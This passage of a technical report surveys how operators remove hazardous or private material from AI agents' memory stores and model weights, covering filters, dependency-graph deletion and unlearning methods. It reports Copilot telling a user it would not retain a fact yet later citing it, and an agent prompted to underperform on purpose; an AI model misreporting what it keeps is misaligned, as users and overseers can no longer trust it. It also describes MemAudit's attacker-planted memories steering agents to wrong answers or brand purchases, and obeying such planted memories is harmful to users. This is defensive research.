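The table applies the same arithmetic to measured error rates. It includes results from *SITO* (2026), which tested a commercial filter for harmful messages, such as bullying and romance scams, on English text. For the keyword filter, the third column gives the share of all documents in web training text that the filter flagged.

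| Filter | Recall | Harmless items flagged | Hazardous share of flagged passages | Chance that at least one of ten copies survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 95% | 1% | 1.9% | 40% |
| Toxin requests, *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | 98.9% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 11% |
| Harmful messages, *SITO* | 88.6% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 70% |
| Keyword filter, O'Brien and colleagues | 98.0% | 8.4% | 0.2% | 18% |

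The keyword filter's precision drops from 58% to 0.2% because more than a third of the documents in its original test were hazardous, compared with one in 5,000 here.

A second filter helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless passages, independently of the first filter, it would cut the 9,998 false alarms to about 100. But both filters are likely to misjudge the same borderline passages. Requiring both to flag a passage also means missing more hazardous material. If each filter independently catches 95% of it, the pair catches about 90%.

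Finding out what a filter has missed is harder still. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) describes a common check. After removing papers that closely matched earlier preprints, the researchers searched by hand for earlier versions of a random 200 of the remaining papers and found them for one (0.5%). This check works when misses are fairly common. But if a million passages include 200 hazardous ones and a filter has caught 190, a random sample of 200 from the rest has about a 0.2% chance of including one of the ten it missed. An operator would learn more by planting harmless test passages on the topic, or by reading the passages that scored just below the filter's threshold.

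### Marking first and erasing after review

If an operator erases everything the filter flags, about 10,000 harmless passages disappear along with the 200 hazardous ones. Marking the passages instead hides them from searches just as quickly, and the operator can restore the harmless ones later. Reviewing all 10,198 passages at one minute each takes 170 hours, or about four weeks for one person. The operator can therefore use a low threshold for flagging, because a false alarm hides a useful passage for only a few weeks and takes a minute to review.

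The EU's rules on terrorist content allow for mistakes in a similar way. Hosts must keep removed material for six months so that the people who posted it can contest its removal.

A search engine's deletion mark isn't a safe way to hide passages that are awaiting review. In Lucene, a routine merge could erase a marked passage before anyone has reviewed it. The operator should keep the original text elsewhere until the review is over, or use a separate label that hides passages from searches but doesn't affect merges.

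Hazardous passages stay on disk during the review, so reviewers should start with the highest-scoring ones. Most false alarms will probably concern harmless biology or chemistry, so an agent that helps biologists could lose access to many of its most useful notes until reviewers reach them.

### Tracing bad behaviour back to a memory

In *MemAudit*, Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026) start from something an agent did wrong and look for the stored memories that caused it. They tested this on two agents whose memories an attacker had corrupted through ordinary conversation. One answered questions, and gave wrong answers when the question contained the word "food". The other shopped online, and bought a particular brand's product when someone wanted a toothbrush.

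MemAudit works in four steps:

1. It collects cases of bad behaviour and the memories that the agent retrieved in each.
2. It removes one of those memories, runs the case again and measures how much the harm falls. This is the memory's influence.
3. It links similar memories in a graph and measures how much each one contradicts its neighbours. This is its oddity.
4. It puts both measures on the same scale, ranks the memories by 0.6 × influence + 0.4 × oddity, and removes those at the top.

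With GPT-4o as the agent's model, the attack's success rate fell from 70.0% to 0% in question answering and from 83.3% to 0% in shopping. When the same number of memories were deleted at random, the rates were 74.0% and 87.3%. Both measures were necessary, since choosing memories by influence alone gave rates of 32.0% and 48.3%, and choosing them by oddity alone gave 46.0% and 47.2%.

The results with a weight of 0.6 may overstate how well the method works. Tan and colleagues tried four weights on these tasks, and 0.6 worked best. With 0.4 or 0.8, the attack still succeeded in 29% to 36% of cases on GPT-4o. An operator facing a new attack wouldn't know the best weight in advance.

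The method also fails when there are too many planted memories. In question answering, it stopped the attack completely when planted memories made up 20% of the store, but at 25% the attack still succeeded 60% of the time. In shopping, it worked at 15% and failed at 24%. The influence score fails because the method measures it by removing one memory at a time. If two memories can each cause the harm, removing only one changes nothing, so both score zero. The oddity score fails because planted memories agree with one another.

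True but dangerous facts are harder to find this way, even when they are rare. A planted memory tends to contradict the genuine ones around it, while an accurate note on a pathogen fits in with the other biology notes. There may also be no bad behaviour to trace, because Note 7 may go unused for years until someone asks about it, and the agent's answer will then be correct.

An operator could create cases by asking the agent test questions about the topic and measuring how much each retrieved note influences hazardous answers. But recognising a hazardous answer requires another topic filter, which would make the same kinds of error. And if the procedure is already in the model's weights, the model would answer even without note 7, so the note would score zero.

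Measuring how training text influences a model can reveal hazardous material that a topic filter would miss. Rathi and Radford point out that some text improves a model's abilities in a subject without containing knowledge of that subject. *Bergson* (2026) describes software that ranks training text by its influence on a model. Removing the text it ranked highly hurt a model's performance on biosecurity questions far more than removing text at random.

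### Harmless notes that are dangerous together

Some notes are hazardous only in combination. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) studies a harmless version of this with tables held by different agents. One table might match customer numbers to names, and another might match the same numbers to products. Neither table links a name to a product, but someone with both can work out who bought a particular medicine.

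*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) defines privacy harms that arise only from a chain of steps. Each step must be lawful by itself, the harm must depend on every step, and the whole chain must carry information out of the setting in which someone shared it, with a real effect on that person. A reviewer who looks at only one step will therefore be right to find nothing wrong. Better filters don't solve this problem, because even a filter that judged each individual note perfectly would pass them all.

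Checking every combination of passages soon becomes impractical. A store of 1,000 passages contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. A store of a million passages contains about 500 billion pairs, so a filter with a 1% false alarm rate would flag about five billion harmless pairs.

Checking what the agent produces is more manageable. *SciHazard* (2026) breaks a model's answer into up to ten technical claims and searches the web to see whether each is already public. Even if every claim is public, a reviewing model can still rate the answer as high-risk if the answer is the first to combine them into a workable harmful procedure. An operator could run a similar check on the notes an agent retrieves before they enter the prompt, which would take one check per search instead of billions in advance.

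Once the operator knows of a dangerous combination, they can break it within the store by deleting any one of its necessary parts. The best part to delete is the one with the fewest legitimate uses and the fewest other sources, because an agent with web access can look up a deleted textbook fact in seconds. Neither the check nor the deletion stops a person who asks for the parts in separate conversations and combines them without the agent.

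## What has to go when an agent has summarised and copied what it read?

An agent that has read a hazardous note may have copied or summarised parts of it in other notes, and deleting the original leaves those in place. To remove the content, the operator has to find everything the agent wrote with that note in its prompt, and decide what to do with items that also contain harmless material. A search engine doesn't have this problem with its documents, because indexing a document doesn't create new ones.

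### Two rules for deleting what depends on note 7

Suppose the agent has written three notes since it read note 7. Note 1,001 summarises notes 7 and 8, and note 8 is harmless. Note 1,002 is a *reflection*, a general lesson the agent drew from note 7 alone. Note 1,003 is a work plan based on the summary.

A *dependency graph* records these links as arrows from each source to the items the agent wrote from it. *Reachability* deletes every item an operator can reach from note 7 by following the arrows. *Reference counting* counts each item's remaining sources and deletes the item only when none are left.

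| Item | Sources | If only note 7 is deleted | Reachability | Reference counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 8 | None in the store | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Note 1,001 (summary) | Notes 7 and 8 | Stays | Goes | Stays, with one source left |
| Note 1,002 (reflection) | Note 7 | Stays | Goes | Goes |
| Note 1,003 (plan) | Note 1,001 | Stays | Goes | Stays |

Reference counting, which programmers use to find data that a program no longer needs, deletes less but can leave the dangerous procedure in the summary. The count for note 1,001 shows that note 8 still supports part of the summary, but not whether the summary still describes the procedure.

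The operator can also delete the summary and have a model write a new one from note 8 alone, then redo the plan from the new summary. This keeps the harmless material but takes two extra model calls.

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) applies reachability to chats. If the model had message *m* in its prompt when it wrote message *m*′, then *m*′ depends on *m*, and so does everything that depends on *m*′. In one example, a user says in message 1 that they live in Paris, and the model repeats this in message 2. Deleting those two messages isn't enough, because a reader can still work out where the user lives from the model's later replies, messages 4 and 8. Following the dependencies from message 1 finds all three replies (2, 4 and 8).

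Limiting how far back the model can see doesn't solve the problem. In another of Ohrimenko's examples, the model saw only the last five messages, so it could no longer see message 1 when it wrote message 8. Message 8 still revealed the location, because the model could see message 4, which it had written when message 1 was still visible.

### What counts as a source?

The graph is reliable only if its arrows are correct. Ameur and colleagues compared a strict and a loose rule for drawing them. Under the strict rule, everything in the prompt when the model writes an item counts as a source, while under the loose rule only the three items with embeddings closest to the new text count.

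The strict rule comes with a proof, which takes the items in the order the agent wrote them. If nothing in an item's prompt came from note 7, nothing in the item can have come from note 7 either. The proof doesn't cover information the model learned in training, or a second source that repeats what is in the note.

In the test with 35 planted secrets, the researchers recovered nothing after deleting by the strict rule. But this removed 526 items, including about half of the 967 memories the model had written. The loose rule removed only 56 items, but the topics of three secrets survived in memories the rule had not linked to them.

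The strict rule deletes so much because a typical summary has many messages behind it. If an operator deletes a random share *p* of all messages, a memory with *f* messages behind it survives with a probability of about

(1 − *p*)^*f*

A memory derived from 100 messages has about a 37% chance of surviving when 1% of messages are deleted. In the largest test, the model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, so each memory traced back to an average of 181.5 messages. Deleting 1% of the messages removed 73.0% of the memories. When the model instead wrote from four messages at a time and saw no earlier summaries, the same deletion removed only 3.8%.

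With whole-session summaries, losing memories in the 1% deletion lowered the agent's score for matching the words of correct answers from 27.8 to 13.8 out of 100. The score returned to 27.9 after the model rewrote those memories from the surviving messages.

Writing each memory from a few messages, rather than a whole session, makes later deletion much less destructive. It also makes it more important to trace which memories came from a deleted message, because the model copied 68 of 71 secrets word for word into these memories, compared with 60 when it summarised whole sessions. Deleting only the original messages would therefore leave more secrets behind.

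The formula also assumes that notes are deleted at random. Hazardous notes on one subject probably come from a few conversations, so deleting them should affect fewer summaries than deleting the same number at random.

Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, limits how much has to be deleted by choosing what goes into each prompt. It retrieves at most five earlier messages that are relevant to the user's question. Unlike most chatbots, it doesn't automatically include the latest exchange. If it did, each reply would depend on the one before, and deleting one message would mean deleting everything after it.

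Ameur and colleagues also found a way to apply the reachability rule without searching for the dependent items. Their encryption system, Linera, computes the key for a derived note from the keys of all its sources. The key for note 1,001 would depend on the keys for notes 7 and 8, and the key for the plan would depend on the key for note 1,001. Destroying the key for note 7 would therefore make notes 7, 1,001, 1,002 and 1,003 unreadable. Note 8 would stay readable because it has its own key.

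Both systems need a record of every prompt from the start. An operator without one can at least rule out everything the agent wrote before note 7 arrived, then search the later notes for the hazardous material.

### What happens to a secret in a summary

*AfterDeleteBench* measured how much a surviving summary can reveal. The researchers gave an agent an invented code, built a summary by copying the text of the agent's notes, and then deleted the original note. The agent gave the correct code in 68% of cases when asked once. Matched agents that had never seen the code gave it in none of 200 cases. When the researchers also deleted the summary and rebuilt it from the remaining notes, the recovery rate fell to zero.

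*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a lower rate, about 20%, with summaries that a model had written as lists of key facts. Deleting only the original text made no measurable difference to what the summaries revealed. The rate was lower because most of the summaries had never included the code. A random code is easy to leave out, but a summary of a laboratory note would probably keep the main steps of the procedure.

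Chen and colleagues tried three ways of cleaning the summaries: rewriting them from the cleaned text, deleting the affected ones, and replacing the code with a marker. Each reduced recovery to zero in tests on 50 chat histories. However, the survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives recovery rates of 10% to 11% for rewriting in Chen and colleagues' study, so that result is less certain than the other two.

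A secret can also survive in pieces. *AfterDeleteBench* split each code into three parts, kept them in separate notes and made the rule for joining them public. Three models rebuilt the full code in 62% to 99% of cases. With one part missing, they never produced the full code, but they often revealed the other two parts.

These tests used random codes, which no model could have learned in training. But a model might already know a real hazardous procedure and add it to the new summary, even though its prompt contained only note 8. The operator should therefore check rewritten summaries for hazardous material before the agent can use them.

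### Synchronized Backflow Unlearning

*Agentic Unlearning* aims to prevent backflow, the return of deleted content from the weights to the memory store. A leftover note in the store can also bring deleted content back into the agent's answers, or into the weights if a developer later trains the model on the agent's records.

The paper's method, Synchronized Backflow Unlearning, dates from February 2026. It cleans the memory store first and the weights second, so that the model doesn't relearn the content from the store during training. The memory half works as follows:

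1. The software adds the note's number to a blocklist, and searches drop any note on the list.
2. It follows the dependency graph from the note to summaries, reflections and entries in a *knowledge graph*, a network of facts about people and things.
3. It marks dependent reflections as outdated, lowers the reference counts of shared items, and removes items whose count has reached zero.
4. It deletes the original note and its embedding.
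5. It rebuilds the vector index once the blocklist holds more than 100 notes.

Apart from the steps that follow the graph, this is how search engines handle deletion. The blocklist entry works like a tombstone, and the rebuild cleans the index later. The rebuild threshold has the same weakness as other count-based thresholds, since an operator who blocks only note 7 may never reach it.

Blocked notes can also crowd live ones out of the search results, as marked items can in a vector index, so the software fetches two to three times as many candidates as the agent needs. That may not be enough if the operator has just blocked a whole subject.

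The paper describes two different rules for shared items. Its formula removes everything reachable from the deleted note, so notes 1,001, 1,002 and 1,003 would all go. But its step-by-step procedure is designed to keep items that also have other sources, so note 1,001 would stay and could still describe the dangerous procedure. The promise that blocked items never appear in searches wouldn't help, because the blocklist contains note 7 but not the summary.

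The blocklist can't stop the agent from saving the content again either, because it lists only note numbers. *AfterDeleteBench* tested a filter that checks each proposed note against a fingerprint of the deleted secret. The filter blocked exact copies but had no effect on copies already in the store.

In the same study, saving a recovered code made it easier to recover later, at least for Qwen. The model gave the code in a new session in all 76 cases when the agent had been able to save it, and in 64 of 76 when it hadn't. The effect was small or absent in the two other models.

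The half of Synchronized Backflow Unlearning that changes the model's weights is meant to prevent the model from regenerating the content. It trains the model to keep answering retained questions correctly. On the forget set, it pushes the model's output probabilities towards those of a model with random weights, so that the trained model becomes unsure of the answer instead of confidently wrong.

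### How much did the agent forget?

The researchers tested the method on a medical model with 2,000 stored entries. They chose 100 questions for the agent to forget from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. With the memory store, accuracy on those questions fell from 78% to 14%, while accuracy on retained questions rose from 54% to 56%. In a separate test, they stored entries, deleted them and then asked about them. The share of searches that found the deleted material fell from 100% to 0%.

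Yet the full agent answered 73% of the forgotten questions correctly, compared with 89% before the notes were removed. Searches no longer found the notes, but the agent could still produce most of the knowledge. That may be acceptable for a request to remove particular records, but it would be a failure if the questions were about making a pathogen.

The paper also tested each half of the method separately. The last column below shows how well an outsider could tell from the model's outputs whether a question was in its training data, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

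| Version | Forgotten questions answered | Other test questions answered | Training-data test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 89.3% | 91.0% | 0.637 |
| Memory half only | 85.7% | 88.3% | 0.621 |
| Weight half only | 74.3% | 91.0% | 0.583 |
| Both halves | 73.0% | 92.5% | 0.552 |

Almost all the forgetting came from the part of the method that works on the model's weights. Adding the part that works on memory lowered accuracy on the forgotten questions by only 1.3 points, about as much as the full method's score varied between runs. The drop should have been larger if leftover notes had been bringing many answers back, so these results are weak evidence that backflow undoes unlearning. Adding the memory part did bring results on the training-data test closer to chance.

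Another test compared the method with simpler ways of cleaning the store, using questions from a second exam collection, MedMCQA. The agent answered 88.3% of the questions it was meant to forget after plain deletion, 82.7% after the researchers rebuilt the index, and 71.3% with the full method. An agent with a memory rebuilt from only the retained data answered 72.0%.

That would be a good result for the full method, but the paper labels the numbers inconsistently. It describes this comparison as involving 100 forgotten items, but the full method's row is identical, down to the error margins, to one reported elsewhere in the paper for 1,000 items, where two of the columns have different headings. It's therefore unclear whether all four methods were tested on forgetting the same material.

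### What a dependency graph misses

A dependency graph records only how information passed from one item to another, so it does not link independent notes that support the same conclusion. *MemCut* gives the example of a contract that names a firm, a filing that names the firm's owner, and a dinner record that names the owner's spouse. Together they can reveal a relationship that the user has asked the agent to forget, although none of them states it.

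To make an agent forget a fact, the operator has to delete every direct statement of it and at least one item from every combination that implies it. The facts in *MemCut* had about 16 such combinations each. Deleting an average of three well-chosen messages per fact, and never more than five, was enough to remove an item from every combination.

Finding those messages was much harder. The researchers had each memory system search for 20 candidate messages, then let a model delete the ten it considered most relevant. A model given all the surviving evidence could still recover 39% to 76% of the facts. The agents themselves usually answered fewer questions because their searches missed some of the evidence.

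An agent in the middle of a task also holds copies outside its memory store. They may be in a summary of the current conversation, in a planned action, or in the *KV cache*, which stores calculations for text the model has already processed. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) reports that deleting stored memories did not change how much such agents leaked. Agents told to forget the information still revealed it every time under determined questioning.

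The paper proves that an agent can keep its work from before it read the target, but must redo every step from that point on to match an agent that never saw it. If an agent read note 7 at step 40 of a 50-step task, it has to redo the 11 steps from 40 to 50. In the tests, replaying only the affected steps worked as well as restarting the whole task, and required processing as little as a ninth of the text. An operator who finds hazardous material in the store should therefore also stop or replay any task that has already used it.

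### How memory products handle deletion

Some memory systems keep old information on purpose. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes Kumiho, which keeps every version of a belief and uses tags to show which is current. Normal searches leave out the old versions, but a user can still ask for them. Zep, another memory system, gives a superseded fact an end date and keeps it in the graph. Keeping old versions is useful if someone has moved house and later wants to know their old address. It's wrong for note 7, because anyone who asks for past versions could still read the procedure.

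According to *Agentic Unlearning*, Mem0 removes individual entries but relies on the application to keep deletion consistent across the rest of the system. In the version that *MemLeak* (2026) tested, Mem0 searched for entries similar to the user's request and deleted the matches. It didn't follow links to derived facts, and it left image files and their embeddings in place.

*MemLeak* also simulated Letta, which gives a model a numbered list of memories and asks which ones to delete. This can catch a paraphrase that a similarity search misses, but only if the model recognises that the memory is related to the request.

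*Secure Forgetting* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines deletion with instructions, for owners who can't change the model's weights. The method removes the relevant memory entries, then uses a smaller model to turn the deletion request into a prompt that steers the agent away from the forgotten material. The researchers train the smaller model by trying several prompts and rewarding those that make the agent behave as requested.

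They distinguish three kinds of request:

- *State*: a self-driving car must forget the location of a private home and stop going there.
- *Trajectory*: a household robot must forget a sequence of movements that reveals its owner's illness, though it may still visit each place separately.
- *Environment*: a delivery drone must forget an entire industrial zone and fly there as if for the first time.

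Ye and colleagues say that deleting memories is not enough on its own because the agent may acquire them again. They report that their prompts also prevented an adversary from inferring what the agent had forgotten. But in the drone example, the prompt instructs the agent to perform worse on purpose, which only suppresses an ability it still has. Instructions failed in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, which is a reason for caution, although *Secure Forgetting* also deletes the stored entries. For hazardous material, the prompt may also reveal to anyone who reads it which subject the agent is hiding.

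### Deleting a memory from a chat assistant

Popular assistants often keep a fact both in a list of saved memories and in the chat where the user mentioned it. In a September 2026 paper, Ohrimenko examined the deletion options of three assistants.

| Assistant | What a user can delete | Where the fact may remain |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A whole chat, or information in its saved memories | In the chat, if the user deletes only the memory |
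| Copilot | A whole chat, or a saved memory | In the chat, if the user deletes only the memory |
| Gemini | A whole chat, or a single prompt | In replies that drew on the deleted prompt |

According to OpenAI's documentation, as Ohrimenko cites it, removing information may require deleting the chat in which the user shared or referred to it. ChatGPT had no option to delete a single prompt, so the user would also lose the rest of that conversation.

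Asking the assistant to forget didn't work either. After Ohrimenko asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, it brought the fact up again in the next interaction. Ohrimenko also deleted a fact from Copilot's saved memory and asked Copilot to forget it. Copilot replied that it wouldn't retain the information, but referred to it later because it was still in the chat history. The companies acknowledged Ohrimenko's reports.

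## What does unlearning change in a model's weights, and does the knowledge come back?

An agent without note 7 may still give the same procedure from its model's weights. Developers use weight-level unlearning to prevent this. Most methods lower a model's score on tests of the chosen subject, but a short period of further training usually brings much of the knowledge back. Some newer methods resist this recovery better, though mostly in their developers' own tests.

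### Why weights have no entry to delete

A fact in a model depends on many weights, and each weight helps to produce many facts, so the fact has no single location, unlike a note in a memory store.

A hypothetical model has only two weights, *a* = 3 and *b* = 2. It answers question A by adding them, which gives 5, and question B by subtracting *b* from *a*, which gives 1. Setting *a* to zero makes the answer to A wrong, but it also changes the answer to B from 1 to −2. Bringing A to zero while keeping B at 1 requires changing both weights, to 0.5 and −0.5. If the model also answers question C by computing 2*a* + *b*, that answer falls from 8 to 0.5, because the change was chosen to preserve only B.

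Unlearning a real model is a similar search over billions of weights. The developer supplies a forget set and a retain set, and training looks for weights that do badly on the first and well on the second. The forget set is often just a sample of text on the subject, since the developer may not know which documents the model learned it from. Most methods minimise a sum of this form, according to the September 2026 survey by Xu and colleagues:

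total loss = λ₁ × forget loss + λ₂ × retain loss

A *loss* is a number that training is designed to minimize, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between forgetting and retaining. Some methods add a penalty for moving far from the original weights. Methods differ mainly in the forget loss, which determines what the model learns to do instead of answering.

### Three ways to make a model stop answering

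*Gradient difference* reverses ordinary training on the forget set. A model's usual prediction loss on a text is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gives to the correct words. Gradient difference puts a minus sign in front of this loss for the forget set and keeps the usual loss for the retain set:

loss = −(prediction loss on forget set) + α × (prediction loss on retain set)

The model learns to assign less and less probability to the correct answer, but it doesn't learn any particular answer to replace it. If that probability, *p*, falls from 0.8 to 0.01, the prediction loss rises from 0.22 to 4.6, and at 0.0001 it reaches 9.2. The loss has no upper limit, so training keeps lowering *p* long after the model has stopped giving the answer.

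Training with a reversed loss can wreck the model. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) did this without a retain set in *Negative Preference Optimization*, the model's usefulness on other tasks quickly dropped to zero and it produced gibberish. They traced the collapse to the size of the weight updates, which doesn't shrink even for examples the model has already forgotten.

Their own method, *negative preference optimization* (NPO), makes the push fade. It compares *p* with *p*₀, the probability that the original model gave to the same answer:

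loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (*p*/*p*₀)^β)

Differentiating this gives the reversed loss's push multiplied by 2*r*^β/(1 + *r*^β), where *r* = *p*/*p*₀. At the start *r* is 1, so the two methods push equally hard. Once the answer is 100 times less likely than at the start, NPO's push is about 2% of the reversed loss's with β = 1, and 77% with β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes the reversed loss.

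Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a set of invented biographies of 200 authors. Earlier methods worked poorly for forgetting 10% of the data, while NPO gave reasonable results at 50%. Zhang and colleagues also added a retain loss. Xu and colleagues note in their survey that giving this loss more weight improved both forgetting and usefulness up to a point, after which it weakened the forgetting.

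*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) works on the model's internal activity instead of its answers. As a model reads, each layer turns every word into a list of numbers, called *activations*, and passes them to the next layer. RMU chooses one layer and trains on

loss = ‖*h* − *c*·*u*‖² on the forget set + α × ‖*h* − *h*₀‖² on the retain set

Here *h* is the layer's current activations, *h*₀ the original model's, *u* a fixed random direction and *c* a number that sets its strength. If the layer had only two activations, a hazardous sentence might produce (3, 1) while the random target is (−4, 5). The squared distance is 49 + 16 = 65, and training changes the weights to reduce it towards zero. The later layers then receive a meaningless signal, and the model guesses or produces gibberish. On harmless text, the second term keeps the activations where they were.

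Other methods specify more precisely what the model should output instead. *Maximum entropy* trains it to assign equal probability to every possible next word. Another trains it on wrong answers, so it may confidently state falsehoods.

### What RMU achieved in 2024

RMU comes from *The WMDP Benchmark*, the 2024 paper that introduced the WMDP questions. An early version of the paper described the method as CUT, which steered activations from those of an "expert" prompt towards those of a "novice" prompt, whereas RMU steers them in a random direction. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) treats CUT and RMU as two names for one method. It also reports that the public test has 3,668 questions, fewer than the 4,157 in the early version of the WMDP paper.

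The table gives the early version's results as percentages. Guessing would score 25%. MMLU is a broad exam in academic subjects.

| Model | Biology questions | Cybersecurity questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, unlearned | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Yi-34B, unlearned | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

The biology forget set consisted of papers the experts had used to write the questions, which may have made the test easier to pass. But the researchers also had 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. Both before and after unlearning, each model scored about the same on these as on the public questions, so the effect extended to more dangerous material.

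It also extended to harmless material. Scores on college biology and computer science held up, but scores on introductory virology and computer security fell sharply. The retain set was general text from Wikipedia, so nothing in the training protected virology, just as nothing protected question C in the example with two weights. The researchers didn't try to remove chemistry, because they weren't sure the safety benefit would outweigh the damage.

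Some evidence also suggested that the knowledge was gone. Simple classifiers trained to read the right answer from the unlearned model's activations did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for a prompt that would extract an answer failed after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours, although it had succeeded on the original model in under 50 steps. The search covered only one question from each subject.

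The method itself gave reason for doubt because RMU changed the weights in only three layers. The other layers kept their original weights and whatever those weights contributed to the removed knowledge.

### Retraining on some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set out to distinguish removing knowledge from hiding it. Under their strict definition, a fact is removed only if the final weights do not depend on what the fact was. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 and the model had learned that instead, the weights after unlearning should be no different, apart from the randomness of training. In mathematical terms, the *mutual information* between the weights and the answer is zero, so knowing all the weights would not help someone guess the year.

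Nobody can compute this for a large model, so they estimated it with an experiment:

1. They collected 785 facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and divided them into five groups of 157.
2. They unlearned all 785.
3. They retrained the model on four of the groups, or 628 facts.
4. They asked about the 157 facts in the fifth group.

The retraining never includes the last 157 facts, so if the model answers questions about them well, it must still have held them. This is possible if unlearning mainly adds one change that hides all the facts. Retraining on some of them would then reverse that change and bring back the others. For hazardous knowledge, this is more worrying than ordinary retraining, because a person who knows part of a subject could retrain the model on that part to recover parts they don't know.

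Deeb and Roger mostly used Llama 3, a model with eight billion weights. They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, at strengths that lowered the model's accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%. For every method, the unlearned model's accuracy on the last group after retraining was at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

That ratio slightly overstates the recovery, since random guessing would get a quarter of the questions right. If the original model scored 65%, the unlearned model would score 88% of that, or about 57%. It would have regained 32 of the 40 points above chance, or about 80%. Most of the knowledge of historical dates still came back even when RMU was made so strong that accuracy on retained questions fell to 25%.

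The result was different for facts the model had learned only recently. The researchers taught it the birth years of invented people and then had it unlearn them. Recovery was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, though it stayed high for RMU. Knowledge from a brief extra round of training may be shallower and so easier to remove. TOFU's invented authors are also recent additions to the model, so NPO's success there is weak evidence that it can remove knowledge of pathogens that a model learned in its main training.

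### When forgetting is permanent

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) extended such tests to more methods and to long series of deletion requests. It classified the results by whether the model also lost other abilities and whether brief retraining reversed the loss. Ideally, the loss is permanent and limited to the target.

The table shows three of their runs with Yi-6B. The text to be removed was harmless scientific abstracts and computer code. The original model's accuracy was 78.9% on this text and 65.5% on the text to be kept.

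| Unlearning run | Removed text, after unlearning | Removed text, after retraining | Retained text, after unlearning | Retained text, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 requests, small changes to the weights | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| 100 requests, learning rate six times higher | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| 50 requests, changing only selected weights | 27.8% | 31.5% | 51.4% | 53.5% |

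Retraining almost completely restored the model that the first run appeared to have ruined. Accuracy on the removed text rose to 80.0%, though some of that rise could be new learning, because the retraining used that same text. But accuracy on the retained text also rose, from 6.2% to 65.0%, even though the retraining didn't include it, so the abilities were still in the weights.

In the second run, the forgetting was permanent because the model was destroyed. The third run comes closest to the ideal, but the model still lost 14 points on retained text, and the retraining used only unrelated data. In the paper's main experiments, as little as 10% of the removed text was enough to restore performance. The third run therefore doesn't show that the knowledge would stay forgotten if someone retrained the model on related material.

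### Why the knowledge returns so quickly

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, based on the directions in which a model's activations vary. They recorded Llama 3.1's activations on text to be forgotten and ranked the directions by how much of the variation each explained. A few dominant directions, shared by many different texts, explained most of it. Many minor directions carried details of individual texts.

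Unlearning mostly changed the dominant directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of those changes. Changes in the minor directions lasted better. With a simplified model of training, the researchers derived how much of a change retraining reverses:

share reversed ≈ 1 − *e*^(−*c*σ²*T*)

Here σ² is the variation along the direction, *T* the number of retraining steps and *c* a constant. If one direction has 100 times the variation of another, retraining that reverses 99% of the change along the first reverses only about 4.5% along the second.

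This also helps explain why related facts return together. Retraining on text about a subject moves the shared directions back, whichever facts the text contains. Xiao and colleagues point out that even fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can sometimes undo unlearning. A company that adapts an unlearned model to its own work could therefore restore hazardous knowledge by accident.

The proposed remedy, *minor component unlearning*, subtracts the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the forget loss, so training has to make its changes mostly in the minor directions.

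### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a model that behaves as if it had never learned something has actually forgotten it. They trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, with Korean as the knowledge to remove. They also trained an *oracle*, a model of the same design, on only the English text. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs on both languages until the two behaved almost identically.

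When the researchers retrained both models on Korean for up to 500 steps, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. Before retraining, it had behaved like a model that never knew Korean, but its weights still contained something that helped it relearn the language. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle.

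*Distillation* trains one model to copy another's outputs. The new model learns only from those outputs, so it mostly doesn't acquire knowledge that the original model holds but no longer expresses. Lee and colleagues therefore applied unlearning to a model in the usual way, then distilled it into a new model with random weights. In the language tests and similar arithmetic tests, the new model relearned the removed skill far more slowly than the unlearned model did.

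Distillation works only if the first model has unlearned the material well. In the arithmetic test, the model unlearned with RMU still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems it should have forgotten, and only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems it should have kept. The model unlearned with maximum entropy solved 1.3% and 80%, respectively. The model distilled from the RMU model was less resistant to relearning than the one distilled from the maximum entropy model.

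Distilling into a completely fresh model is nearly as much work as training from scratch. A cheaper version, called UNDO, damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random number

With α = 0.6, β = 0.1 and a random number of 0.2, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. The weight stays the same at α = 0 and is completely replaced at α = 1. More damage made the model more resistant to relearning but required more training to repair. At UNDO's strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. UNDO used 60% to 80% of the computation of retraining and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

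### Which methods now resist relearning, and at what cost?

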